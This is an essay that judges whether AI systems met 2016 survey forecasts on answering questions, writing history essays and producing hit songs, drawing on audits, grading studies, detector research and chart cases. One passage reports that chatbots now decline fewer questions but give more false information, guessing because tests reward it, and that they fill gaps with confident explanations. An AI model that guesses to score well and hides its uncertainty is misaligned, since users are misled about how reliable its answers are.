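The results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll had changed repeatedly, and the assistants performed poorly on it even after the story had stopped developing. Journalists also found significant problems in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", a question with no agreed answer.

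The audit alone can't show whether the milestones were met. The journalists didn't grade human experts on the same questions, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 20%. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, since AI answers can draw readers away from their sites. And the EBU deliberately tested free products rather than the best that labs could build.

### Why benchmark scores and error rates can both be high

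A benchmark usually marks one short answer to a question whose answer doesn't change. The journalists marked whole passages about current events, in which a single bad claim could count as a significant problem. If an answer contains *n* separate claims, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-p^n$$

A system that scores 98% on single facts could make at least one mistake in about 18% of answers containing ten claims, assuming its errors are independent. Not every mistake would be significant, but a system with a high benchmark score can still make mistakes in many of its longer answers.

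The audit also counted faults that a factoid benchmark does not measure. For example, an assistant that gives Elon Musk's correct birthplace but links to an irrelevant page would pass the benchmark but fail the audit on sourcing.

Reported accuracy also depends on whether unanswered questions count as wrong. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, models without search got only 19–39% of the harder questions right, mostly because they often declined to answer. They got 69–79% of the questions they did answer right.

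### Invented answers

A language model's wrong answers often have the same confident tone and plausible sources as its right ones. Experts also make mistakes, but they are more likely to say when they don't know. A judge comparing the two therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the survey doesn't specify.

Suppose each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer loses *λ* points and a blank scores zero:

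$$\text{score}=\text{right}-\lambda\times\text{wrong}$$

On FutureHouse's test, the biologists got about 68% of all the questions right and 24% wrong, while PaperQA2 got 66% right and 11% wrong. The biologists score slightly higher if wrong answers aren't penalized, but PaperQA2 scores higher if a wrong answer loses even a fifth of a point. The biologists' individual scores varied so much that neither lead is firm.

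Chatbots have since become less likely to decline a question. The EBU found that assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. It cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. It also cites OpenAI researchers who blame tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores higher by guessing.

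This habit is especially damaging on questions without definite answers, where a good answer has to say what isn't known. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know". WebGPT had the related weakness of usually accepting the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment by Nakano and colleagues, it tended to answer less accurately when a question took a conspiracy theory or misconception for granted.

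### The verdicts

On the loose reading, WebGPT met the milestone for questions without definite answers in December 2021, four and a half years before the forecast's 50% date. It seems fair to call a system's answers good if raters prefer them to those of educated people who spent 15 minutes searching. One forum question, which the researchers picked at random, was why society decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT replied that there was no single answer, then described how the history of such words varies and what they have in common.

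On the loose reading, ChatGPT met the open-ended milestone in November 2022, about three years and four months earlier than forecast. This judgment relies on the comparison with doctors and counts training on web pages as finding answers on the internet. Levermore's verdicts on these two milestones are therefore reasonable, although the best evidence for the open-ended one came out after he wrote.

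His verdict on factoids is harder to defend. On the loose reading, which gives credit for speed, GPT-4o with search met the milestone in March 2025, about 19 months after the 50% date. It was much faster than a person with internet access and nearly as accurate, even on questions chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had failed them. Under the one-year rule, this result shows only that the task was feasible by March 2024, so the forecast was about seven months too early. An earlier chatbot with search might have passed if anyone had tested it properly. Still, respondents expected the factoid milestone to come first, and on this evidence it came last, probably because experts make so few mistakes on these questions.

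Read strictly, the factoid and open-ended milestones require a machine to be more accurate than a topic expert on any easily googled question, including one about yesterday's news. Nobody has publicly shown that. DeepSeek's 97% is higher than the 94% from OpenAI's human check, but that check didn't use topic experts. On this reading, the factoid milestone wasn't met by its forecast date, which lowers the researchers' overall score. The open-ended forecast would still be on time if a system met the standard by spring 2027.

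For questions without definite answers, a strict judge would expect responses that are reliably accurate, well sourced and honest about uncertainty. The assistants of mid-2025 clearly fell short of that, so the milestone is not met on this reading, though the forecast runs until mid-2027. The EBU audited free assistants that were well behind the best models of late 2026, and a new audit that also graded human experts could change all three strict verdicts.

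## Can machines write a high-school history essay that earns high grades?

The survey's only school assignment was a history essay that had to receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The aggregate forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to write one by early 2026. Both requirements have been hard to judge, because teachers have graded very few machine-written history essays under controlled conditions and the software schools use to catch cheating changed after ChatGPT came out.

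### Nine out of twenty

When Levermore published his scoring of the survey on 1 March 2023, he marked the essay milestone as unmet. ChatGPT had been public for three months, and he reasoned that if one of its essays had earned high marks at a school, somebody would have talked about it. The marks he could find were low. One high-school teacher judged two ChatGPT history essays worth 9 out of 20 or less. A university essay on social policy, assembled from selected ChatGPT paragraphs, barely passed with 53. He had also read in *The Guardian* that academics had generated exam answers worth full marks, but he discounted this because the article gave no source.

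This verdict surprised several readers, including Alexander, who thought that school essays were one of the main things people used ChatGPT for. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* pointed to a *New York Times* story about a philosophy professor who called an essay the best in the class before the student admitted using ChatGPT. Levermore replied that ChatGPT had probably not written the whole essay. Another commenter sent the whaling essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, but that didn't settle the question either.

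Alexander then found the example that changed Levermore's mind. In February 2023 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, got early access to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. His blog post *I hope you weren't getting too comfortable* describes asking it to write an essay assignment and then complete it. The result ran to several pages, used real examples and included a correct citation, while ChatGPT's attempt at the same task was "an empty shell of an essay". Levermore agreed that Bing met the standard, though he worried that people generally overestimated these systems' essays and that he might be doing the same. He didn't change his published verdict, because Bing's chatbot came out after his cut-off. Counting it would have made the researchers' overall score slightly worse. His later tracker of the milestones lists the essay as unmet in January 2023 and met by January 2024.

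Levermore probably reached the right answer, but on poor evidence. Mollick's essay was about how industries adopt innovations, not about history, and nobody graded it. He wrote only that he suspected Bing would get much higher grades than ChatGPT had. The two essays that scored 9 out of 20 are more relevant because they were graded history essays.

Alexander later dated the achievement to 2023 and wrote that the experts had been exactly right. He was using the median answer of respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50%, which was seven years, or 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, those 20 answers ranged from one year to 20, with the middle half between four and ten. The aggregate forecast, which also includes respondents who were asked about fixed years, was later than 2023, so by that measure the achievement came early.

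### GPT-4's history exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore's post, along with the first results from history exams. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the model's scores on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take after college-level courses. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 got a 5 in US History, which puts a student in roughly the top tenth of test-takers, and a 4 in World History.

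These are the only results here from an exam in school history, but they are weak evidence about essays. The two essays in AP US History make up 40% of the marks, and the rest comes from multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A model that can recall many facts could therefore get a high score overall with mediocre essays. There is some reason to suspect this happened. GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT of 2022, got a 4 in both history exams, although a teacher had judged its history essays worth less than half marks. GPT-4 got only a 4 in US History when it couldn't see the images.

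Both models did badly at AP English Language and AP English Literature, scoring 2 in each. Essays carry more than half of the marks in those exams. On the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, which consists entirely of essays, each scored 4 out of 6. That is about average for graduate school applicants, most of whom have finished or nearly finished a degree, so it would still be a good score for a school pupil.

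Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, criticised how OpenAI ran these tests. The company was grading its own product. It published combined scores, without the essays or their individual marks. One or two contractors graded the written answers, and OpenAI didn't report how often two people marked the same answer or how well they agreed. It also gave the model a template and an example of a good human answer, which a pupil typing in a homework question wouldn't do.

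### Blind marking

Herbold and colleagues took 90 essays that high-school students had posted on an online forum to get feedback on their English. They then asked ChatGPT to write two essays of about 200 words on each topic, one using GPT-3.5 and one using GPT-4. 111 German secondary-school teachers each scored up to six of the 270 essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria. The teachers weren't told who or what had written them. The table shows the average scores on four of the criteria and overall.

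| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Overall (all seven) | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

The students were not native speakers of English, which helps to explain the machines' large lead in language mastery, but GPT-4 was also a full point ahead on logic and composition. A more serious limitation is that the essay topics were general, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, and a writer could argue either side without knowing many facts. Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that invented facts hardly matter in such essays. They matter a good deal in a history essay, where a pupil who invents a whaling statistic should lose marks even if the paragraph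 reads well.

Graders did catch factual errors in a smaller test of ChatGPT, also from 2023. Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don't Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it* describes 27 essays, three for each grade from fourth to twelfth, on prompts from a real English curriculum. A commercial grading service marked them using Tennessee's state rubrics. Every essay passed, but ChatGPT performed like a B or C student in the upper grades. Its ideas were weaker than its prose, which always met the standard, and its five lowest marks, all D+, were for essays on long literary works. One essay named the wrong fairy as the one casting the love spells in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. The models may also have done so poorly in AP English because their essays, though fluent, did not reflect a close enough reading of the books and passages.

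The closest test to a history essay was in a physics course. In December 2022, Will Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University had an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation answer the essay exam for a course on physics in society. Several questions were historical, including one on whether there was a scientific revolution in seventeenth-century Europe. Five markers graded ten complete sets of answers. The average mark was 71%, which equalled the students' average and was just inside the first-class range for British degrees. However, each answer was only 300 words long, too short to test whether the model could develop a long argument without losing track of it.

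*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the most realistic of these experiments. The researchers created 33 fake students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 sets of GPT-4's answers to five real take-home psychology exams. The markers did not know about the experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4 a standard prompt for each question and did not edit its wording. When an essay was too short, they told GPT-4 to continue and joined the pieces without adding any text.

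On average, GPT-4's grades were higher than the real students' by roughly half the distance between one class of degree and the next. In 83.4% of comparisons, its answers to an exam outscored those of an equal number of randomly selected students. The students were unsupervised and could have used AI too, so GPT-4's lead over unaided students may have been larger. But only 17 of the 63 submissions were essays of about 1,500 words, and the rest were sets of short answers.

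Nobody in these studies marked whole school history essays blind. Levermore's teacher and the teacher who read the whaling essay marked only three history essays between them, all written by the weaker ChatGPT of 2022 and early 2023. The larger studies used better methods but covered other subjects.

Later tests have not filled this gap in the evidence. Researchers had the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write coursework essays in computer science and biomedical science in 2024 and again in 2026, and found similar performance both times. The chatbots struggled to keep to lengths above 1,000 words, made up some references and were weak on content and critical analysis. The results are a useful warning about free chatbots but weak evidence of what a leading lab could build.

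Coursework makes up 20% of the marks for A-level history, the exam that pupils in England take at about 18, and Schools Week's *Ofqual boss hears pupils' confessions on AI* notes that the essays can run to 4,000 words. Sir Ian Bauckham, head of the exam regulator Ofqual, told a conference that pupils quietly admit to using AI for such work. *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss* (Booth, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he refused to rule out abolishing such coursework. This suggests that AI's history essays don't reliably get poor marks, but his concern includes essays that pupils have edited and improved, whereas the milestone is about what AI writes alone.

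### What a plagiarism detector did in 2016

In 2016, plagiarism detectors looked for copied text. They broke an essay into short strings of words, searched for these in an index of web pages, published articles and earlier students' work, and reported how much of the essay matched. A teacher then checked whether the matches were quotations, stock phrases or plagiarism.

A language model's essay usually passes a plagiarism detector because the model composes new sentences. Education Next points out that ChatGPT also tends to answer the same question differently each time, and that its answers aren't stored anywhere a detector could search. The Durham answers averaged a 7% match on Turnitin, which many schools and universities use, and 2% on Grammarly's checker. In 2023 Mohammad Khalil and Erkan Er ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two plagiarism detectors and rated 40 of them as highly original.

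Language models made this condition almost irrelevant, but respondents in 2016 may have seen it as a real obstacle. The simplest way for a program to produce a decent essay then would have been to stitch together passages from the web, and the detector would have caught it.

### Detectors of AI writing

Within months of ChatGPT's release, schools could also buy software that looks for signs of machine writing instead of copied text. One approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the essay and assigns each word a probability, *p*, given the words before it. The essay's perplexity over *n* words is

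$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

If the model gives every word in a text a one-in-five chance, the text's perplexity is 5. Chatbots favour likely words more than people do, so their prose tends to have lower perplexity.

Software that detects machine-written text is more likely to misjudge essays by people with a small vocabulary. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as machine-written. They rarely made this mistake with essays by American eighth-graders.

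The other approach is to train a classifier on thousands of human and machine texts and let it find the differences. *ArguGPT* (2023) reports that, when the test essays resembled the training essays, one such classifier correctly identified more than 99% of argumentative essays and 93% of single sentences. Sentence structure alone separated human from machine essays quite well. The signs can be simple. In Herbold and colleagues' collection, every ChatGPT essay opened its final section with "In conclusion".

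A school also has to think about honest pupils. If a share *a* of essays are machine-written, and a detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flagged essays that really are machine-written is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+f(1-a)}$$

In early 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would have caught 26 of them and wrongly flagged 81 of the other 900. OpenAI withdrew it within months. Turnitin first claimed that its own detector caught 97% of machine-written text with fewer than 1% false alarms. At those rates, it would have caught 97 of the 100 machine-written essays and wrongly flagged fewer than nine of the others. Scarfe and colleagues report that Turnitin later found more false alarms in real use than in its laboratory,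 especially when the detector marked less than a fifth of a document as AI writing.

Teachers are not very good at spotting machine-written essays. In *ArguGPT*, 43 English instructors distinguished human essays from machine ones 62% of the time, and 68% after seeing the answers to a first round. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that high-school teachers shown one student essay and one by ChatGPT identified them correctly about 70% of the time, and that confident teachers did no better than the others. The markers at Reading missed 94% of the machine-written submissions. Practice seems to help a lot, however. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited people who constantly use chatbots for their own writing, and a majority vote of five of them misjudged only one of 300 articles.

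### Better detectors and rewriting tools

In 2023 it looked as though detectors would lose this contest. Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland proved a limit on how well any detector can work. Let *T* measure how far the statistical patterns of machine writing differ from those of human writing, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Given one text of each kind, the chance that a detector finds the machine's the more suspicious is at most

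$$\frac12+T-\frac{T^2}{2}$$

When *T* is 0.2, that is 68%, not much better than a coin toss. As models imitate people more closely, *T* should fall.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't determine how large *T* is for a real essay. *T* also grows with length, because small differences accumulate from sentence to sentence, so a 1,000-word essay gives a detector plenty of evidence. Chatbot developers train models to be helpful and clear, not to minimise *T*, and this training gives the models a recognisable style.

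Tests in 2025 supported the more optimistic view. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one on nearly 2,000 human passages and on counterparts written by leading models of the time. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. The free detector did much worse than the commercial ones. The passages included news articles, reviews and extracts from novels, but no school essays. The models of late 2026 are also newer than any in the test.

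Pupils can try to evade detection with rewriting tools, often sold as "humanizers", which rephrase machine text to remove its telltale patterns. Early detectors were ineffective against them. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built one in 2023 that cut the share of machine text caught by DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70% to under 5%, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. Jabarian and Imas put their passages through a commercial tool called StealthGPT. GPTZero, a detector that many teachers use, then missed about half or more of the machine text, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Whether a pupil is caught therefore depends on the school's detector and the pupil's rewriting tool. Rewriting can also introduce clumsy phrases, which could lower the grade.

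Schools' records can't show how often pupils get away with using AI, because they don't include essays that escape detection. Bauckham (2026) wrote in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026* that the number of detected cases of AI misuse "remains relatively low". That could mean that few pupils cheat or that few get caught, and what pupils have told him suggests that few get caught.

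### The verdict on the essay

On the loose reading, GPT-4 met the milestone in March 2023, almost three years before the forecast's 50% date. Teachers who didn't know its essays were machine-written rated them well above students', and a 2016-style plagiarism detector would have found little copied text because the sentences were new. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is more mixed, but someone who gives more weight to the Durham marks than to the 9 out of 20 could choose that model and November 2022 instead.

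On a strict reading, the milestone requires full-length history essays that earn high grades for the writing itself, and the evidence for that is indirect. GPT-4's unedited answers outscored those of psychology undergraduates, and school history is less demanding than a degree course. It seems very likely that GPT-4's history essays would have earned high grades too, provided that the facts were right, so GPT-4 met the milestone on the strict reading as well. A judge who doesn't accept results in psychology as evidence about history should mark the milestone unmet because it hasn't been tested. The forecast would then still count as on time if a convincing test published by early 2027 showed a model succeeding.

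The answer changes if "plagiarism detectors" includes detectors of AI writing. Respondents in 2016, though, were forecasting against the software schools had then, which checked for copied text, and GPT-4 could write an essay without copying. One could argue that the organisers meant whatever software schools use to catch cheats. An essay straight from a chatbot would probably fail against the best AI detectors, pass some of the weaker ones, and have a better chance after rewriting. On that reading, the milestone is open to dispute and may stay that way as detectors and rewriting tools improve.

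## Can machines make a hit song?

Two of the survey's milestones concern pop music: a complete recording of a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, and a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance of the hit by autumn 2027 and of the imitation by spring 2027, so neither date has arrived.

Levermore's February 2023 judgment that both milestones were unmet is hard to dispute. OpenAI's Jukebox, from April 2020, could generate singing in the style of named artists, but it took about nine hours to produce one minute of music, and its songs had no repeating choruses. Google's MusicLM, from January 2023, followed text descriptions well but couldn't sing intelligible lyrics. Suno and Udio, which turn a short description into a complete song with vocals, didn't become popular until 2024.

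### From a prompt to a finished recording

Someone using a song generator might type "a sad country song about a closed cinema". A language model usually writes the lyrics first and may also expand the prompt into a fuller description of the genre, tempo and instruments. Early versions of Suno used ChatGPT for this. Users can also supply their own lyrics, as the people behind several of the charting songs did.

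The sound is harder to generate because a three-minute recording, at 32,000 measurements per second, contains 5.76 million numbers. Engineers therefore train a neural network called a codec to compress audio into a much shorter sequence of tokens and turn those tokens back into sound. Meta published the details of its 2023 generator, MusicGen, whose codec divides each second into 50 steps and describes each step with four tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. Three minutes of music takes 36,000 tokens.

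A transformer generates these tokens in much the same way that a language model generates words. If *c* is the prompt and *x* stands for the tokens, the model learns the probability of a whole recording one token at a time:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},c)$$

The model picks a likely first token, then a likely second one given the first, and so on. The codec then converts the tokens into audio.

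MusicGen makes only instrumental music. YuE, an open model from 2025, uses the same approach to produce songs with singing, up to five minutes long. It uses the design of Meta's Llama language model and predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment. Other generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until music remains. Suno and Udio haven't published full descriptions of their systems.

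The missing choruses in Jukebox's songs show why length matters. To repeat a chorus after a minute, a model generating at MusicGen's rate has to keep track of it across 12,000 tokens. Current generators can do this, and their songs have verses, choruses and endings.

### Small charts and the Hot 100

The "US Top 40" most naturally means the first 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, which combines streaming, radio play and sales. Billboard also publishes "a small legion" of genre and specialist charts, according to MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* Some count only paid downloads, which few people still buy.

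In 2025, "Walk My Walk" by an AI act called Breaking Rust reached number one on Country Digital Song Sales, a chart that a song can enter with only about a thousand sales, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). VICE's *At Least One AI Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts* lists several similar cases from October 2025, including a song that sold 1,000 downloads in the week it charted. A creator's friends and followers could buy that many. By contrast, a song usually needs millions of streams in a week to enter the Hot 100.

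Xania Monet, an AI singer, had somewhat broader success that autumn. Telisha Nikki Jones, a poet, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to complete the songs, according to The Needle Drop's *AI 'artist' Xania Monet debuts on multiple Billboard charts*. "How Was I Supposed to Know" reached No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay, which measures radio play. Billboard counted at least six AI or AI-assisted acts on its charts within a few months, according to RNZ's *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*, and said the true number could be higher because it had become hard to tell which acts used AI.

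The table lists the best-known cases and what people contributed to each.

| Song | Chart position | Date | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How Was I Supposed to Know" (Xania Monet) | No. 30, Adult R&B Airplay | Autumn 2025 | A poet wrote the lyrics |
| "Walk My Walk" (Breaking Rust) | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales | 2025 | Unclear |
| A version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" | No. 2, ARIA's top 20 Australian singles | May 2026 | People wrote the original song, and a producer made the new version |
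| "Rubberz" (Fenix Flexin) | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100 | By 4 August 2026 | Disputed |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" (MEOMURU) | No. 1, Melon Top 100 (South Korea) | November 2026 | Two producers planned, wrote and edited it |

Only "Rubberz" was on the chart that matters most for the milestone, and it is also the song whose origins are most in doubt.

### Who made "Rubberz"?

At the start of summer 2026, Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper and longtime member of the group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz", a synthesizer pop song with vaguely British vocals. Some listeners had suspected that a machine made it even before the official release, when they had heard only short previews. Flexin and his producer denied it for months.

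Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) sets out the evidence that the song was AI-generated. A producer called Medasin showed that Treblo, a song generator, could easily reproduce the voice and tended to reuse phrases from the song's lyrics. One of the song's audio snippets had "Sonauto", Treblo's former name, in its filename. Flexin responded by posting the separate vocal and instrumental tracks as proof that he had recorded them. Medasin then showed that common software can split any finished song into such tracks.

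Treblo released a tool in August to recognise songs made with its generator. When Stereogum uploaded "Rubberz", the result was "Very likely Treblo". The company says that the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Treblo benefits from being linked to a hit, so its claims alone would not be enough evidence, but the filename and Medasin's demonstrations also suggest that the song was made with Treblo's generator.

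Flexin then partly conceded, writing that he had never denied using AI and had said only that it had "nun to do with the recording process" (Catlin 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*). Medasin believes that Flexin took a song from Treblo and layered his own voice over it. If so, the generator supplied most of what people heard, but nobody has established who wrote the words or how much editing followed.

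Flexin's existing audience must also have helped, and the argument over the song's origins may have too. But many established rappers release songs that never come near the Hot 100. "Rubberz" stayed popular for months, even though Stereogum's writer thought it "genuinely terrible" and many listeners had suspected the truth from the start.

### Number one in Korea

"The Adult I Dreamed Of" did better than "Rubberz", but its makers used AI for less of the work. It reached No. 1 on 13 November 2026 on the Top 100 of Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming service, and stayed there for more than a week. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that the two producers behind it had already written for established singers. They used Suno for the vocals, while people did the planning, songwriting and editing. The song came out in June and spread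 as background music for short videos. Its lyrics, about how adult life differs from what children imagine, appealed especially to listeners in their 30s and 40s.

This is good evidence that a song with a synthetic voice can become a national hit, but weak evidence that a machine can compose one. The same is true of the Australian "Like a Prayer". Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, an Associated Press story, describes AI-generated vocals and drums on a song that was a worldwide hit in 1989. By late August, the Australian version had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of a chart for Australian acts.

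Human involvement seems common among people who take AI music seriously. SIQA (2026), an organisation that runs a chart for AI songs, found that 86% of the 1,743 songs it received between April and August involved a meaningful human contribution. SIQA wants the music industry to accept such songs, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the songs that charted fit the same pattern.

### Charts that exclude AI songs

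In July 2026 IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced that songs made with generative AI would qualify for its charts only if they were "substantially human made", used lawful AI services and raised no suspicion of manipulated streams. It applied the rules to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with national groups to extend them to more than 20 others. Neither set of charts covers the United States or the United Kingdom.

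Australia's recording industry association, ARIA (2026), adopted its version within weeks, barring wholly AI-generated tracks starting with its chart dated 31 August. Under ARIA's definitions, an AI lead vocal is enough to make a recording "AI-generated", so "The Adult I Dreamed Of" would be ineligible even though people wrote it. A guest writer in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) complains that the rules ignore AI-assisted songwriting. A person could sing a song that a language model had written, and the recording could still qualify.

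Billboard has been slower to act. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* criticised it for letting AI songs chart without addressing the matter directly. Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, has begun to flag AI-generated songs, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* Billboard will therefore have the information it needs if it decides to exclude them.

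Banning AI songs from the chart would make the milestone harder to judge, because nobody could point to a song's position as proof of its quality. The milestone would be no harder to meet, since a ban wouldn't make the songs worse. Billboard will also start counting YouTube streams again in 2027, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026). Some songs that would have just missed the Top 40 in 2026 will probably reach it under the new formula, and others will drop out.

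### Half the uploads, few of the streams

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The share was about 44% in August, according to News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music ‘stealing’ the charts* (2026). Yet these tracks account for 1–3% of Deezer's streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

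The upload figure mostly reflects how easy songs have become to make. A person with a generator can produce dozens in an afternoon and upload them all, whether or not anyone wants to hear them.

The streaming figure could be low for reasons other than the quality of AI songs. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also get hardly any plays, because listeners spend much of their time on older music and famous artists. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, where many people find new songs. A fairer comparison would give AI songs and songs by equally unknown human musicians the same promotion, then count how often people finished or replayed them.

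Both figures also describe AI music as a whole, while the milestone requires only one good song. At 90,000 a day, Deezer would receive about 33 million AI tracks a year, and a few could be good enough for the Top 40 even if nearly all the rest were bad. Deezer's count also covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it may miss songs that combine human and machine work. Some AI music isn't labelled at all. In *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, Kielty (2026) reports that people who submitted AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks had labelled about a third of them as human-made.

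### Can listeners tell?

In a blind listening test, participants don't know who made a song, so fame and promotion don't affect their answers. Deezer commissioned the largest such test from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries in October 2025. Each person heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and said which ones a machine had made. According to headlines, 97% couldn't tell the difference.

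The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Ipsos failed anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks. Someone guessing by coin toss would fail 87.5% of the time. The respondents failed more often than that, so the AI tracks clearly fooled a lot of people. But three tracks are a tiny sample of music, and Deezer, which sells its ability to detect AI songs, had an interest in showing that people can't detect them on their own.

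Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful experiment in 2025. Participants heard pairs of songs, one made by people and one generated by a Suno user, and had to identify the AI song. When the researchers paired songs at random, participants did little better than chance. When the two songs were musically similar, participants chose correctly about two-thirds of the time. They often mentioned the vocals or technical flaws in the sound as clues.

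That finding matters for the artist milestone because two songs by the same singer are usually very similar, which would make it easier for a listener to notice what was wrong with a fake. Experienced listeners would also know how the singer breathes, rhymes and builds a chorus. Neither experiment recruited experts or compared songs by a single artist, so both were probably much easier for the machine than the survey's test would be.

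An older experiment did involve musicians and a single composer, Johann Sebastian Bach. DeepBach, a program that two researchers in Paris presented in December 2016, harmonised melodies in his style. More than a thousand people, including several hundred professional musicians and music students, took its listening test. They attributed about half of the program's harmonies to Bach, and about three-quarters of Bach's own. Even experienced listeners often made mistakes, but they could tell the difference to some extent. The program also only had to choose notes for existing melodies, without lyrics or a recognisable voice.

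Chart success can't replace such tests, because people evidently don't need to be fooled to like a song. A music critic told The Korea Times that the public can no longer distinguish AI music from human music, and took the Melon number one as a sign of this. But that song's makers had disclosed its AI vocals in the album description, so many people may have enjoyed it knowing what it was. "Rubberz" became a hit while listeners were calling it fake.

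### Sounding like Drake

The most famous imitation of particular artists is "Heart on My Sleeve", which an anonymous producer known as Ghostwriter released in April 2023. Its vocals sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, and the song spread widely before streaming services removed it at the request of Drake's record company, Universal.

A person did most of the creative work on "Heart on My Sleeve." Ghostwriter wrote the song and performed the vocals himself, then used AI to convert his voice into those of Drake and The Weeknd. Voice conversion keeps the words, melody and timing of a performance and changes only who seems to be singing. The milestone requires the machine to produce the song as well, so the track shows only that voice conversion, one of the necessary parts, worked well by 2023.

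When Drake's song "Push Ups" leaked in April 2024, many fans suspected that AI had made it, but it was genuine. Their mistake shows how hard it had become to tell whether a rapper's voice on a low-quality leak was real, though this was not a controlled test.

Modern music generators can probably do more than the companies that own them allow. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. The labels alleged that users had obtained vocals "indistinguishable" from those of Bruce Springsteen, Michael Jackson and ABBA. The labels had an incentive to exaggerate the resemblance, and some of their examples copied existing songs, which is easier than writing a convincing new one. Warner has since settled with both Suno and Udio, and Universal has settled with Udio, according to ArtistDirect.

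Suno now blocks prompts that name an artist. Imitating a living singer is legally risky, so the lack of a public demonstration is especially weak evidence about what a lab could do. The simplest solution would be for a singer to let researchers train a generator on their catalogue. The researchers could then test whether dedicated fans can tell the generated songs from the singer's unreleased recordings. If fans were only guessing, the test would need about 620 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of ruling out an accuracy of 55% or more.

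### The verdicts on the two songs

On the loose reading, Treblo met the Top 40 milestone by early August 2026, about 15 months before the forecast's 50% date. Under this reading, the chart is a gauge of quality, and a person may choose the prompt, edit the result and promote it. It is a close call because No. 58 is outside the Top 40, but radio support could easily explain the difference, and the Korean number one shows that generated vocals can satisfy a mass audience. A judge who doubts that Treblo made most of "Rubberz" should mark the milestone as unmet.

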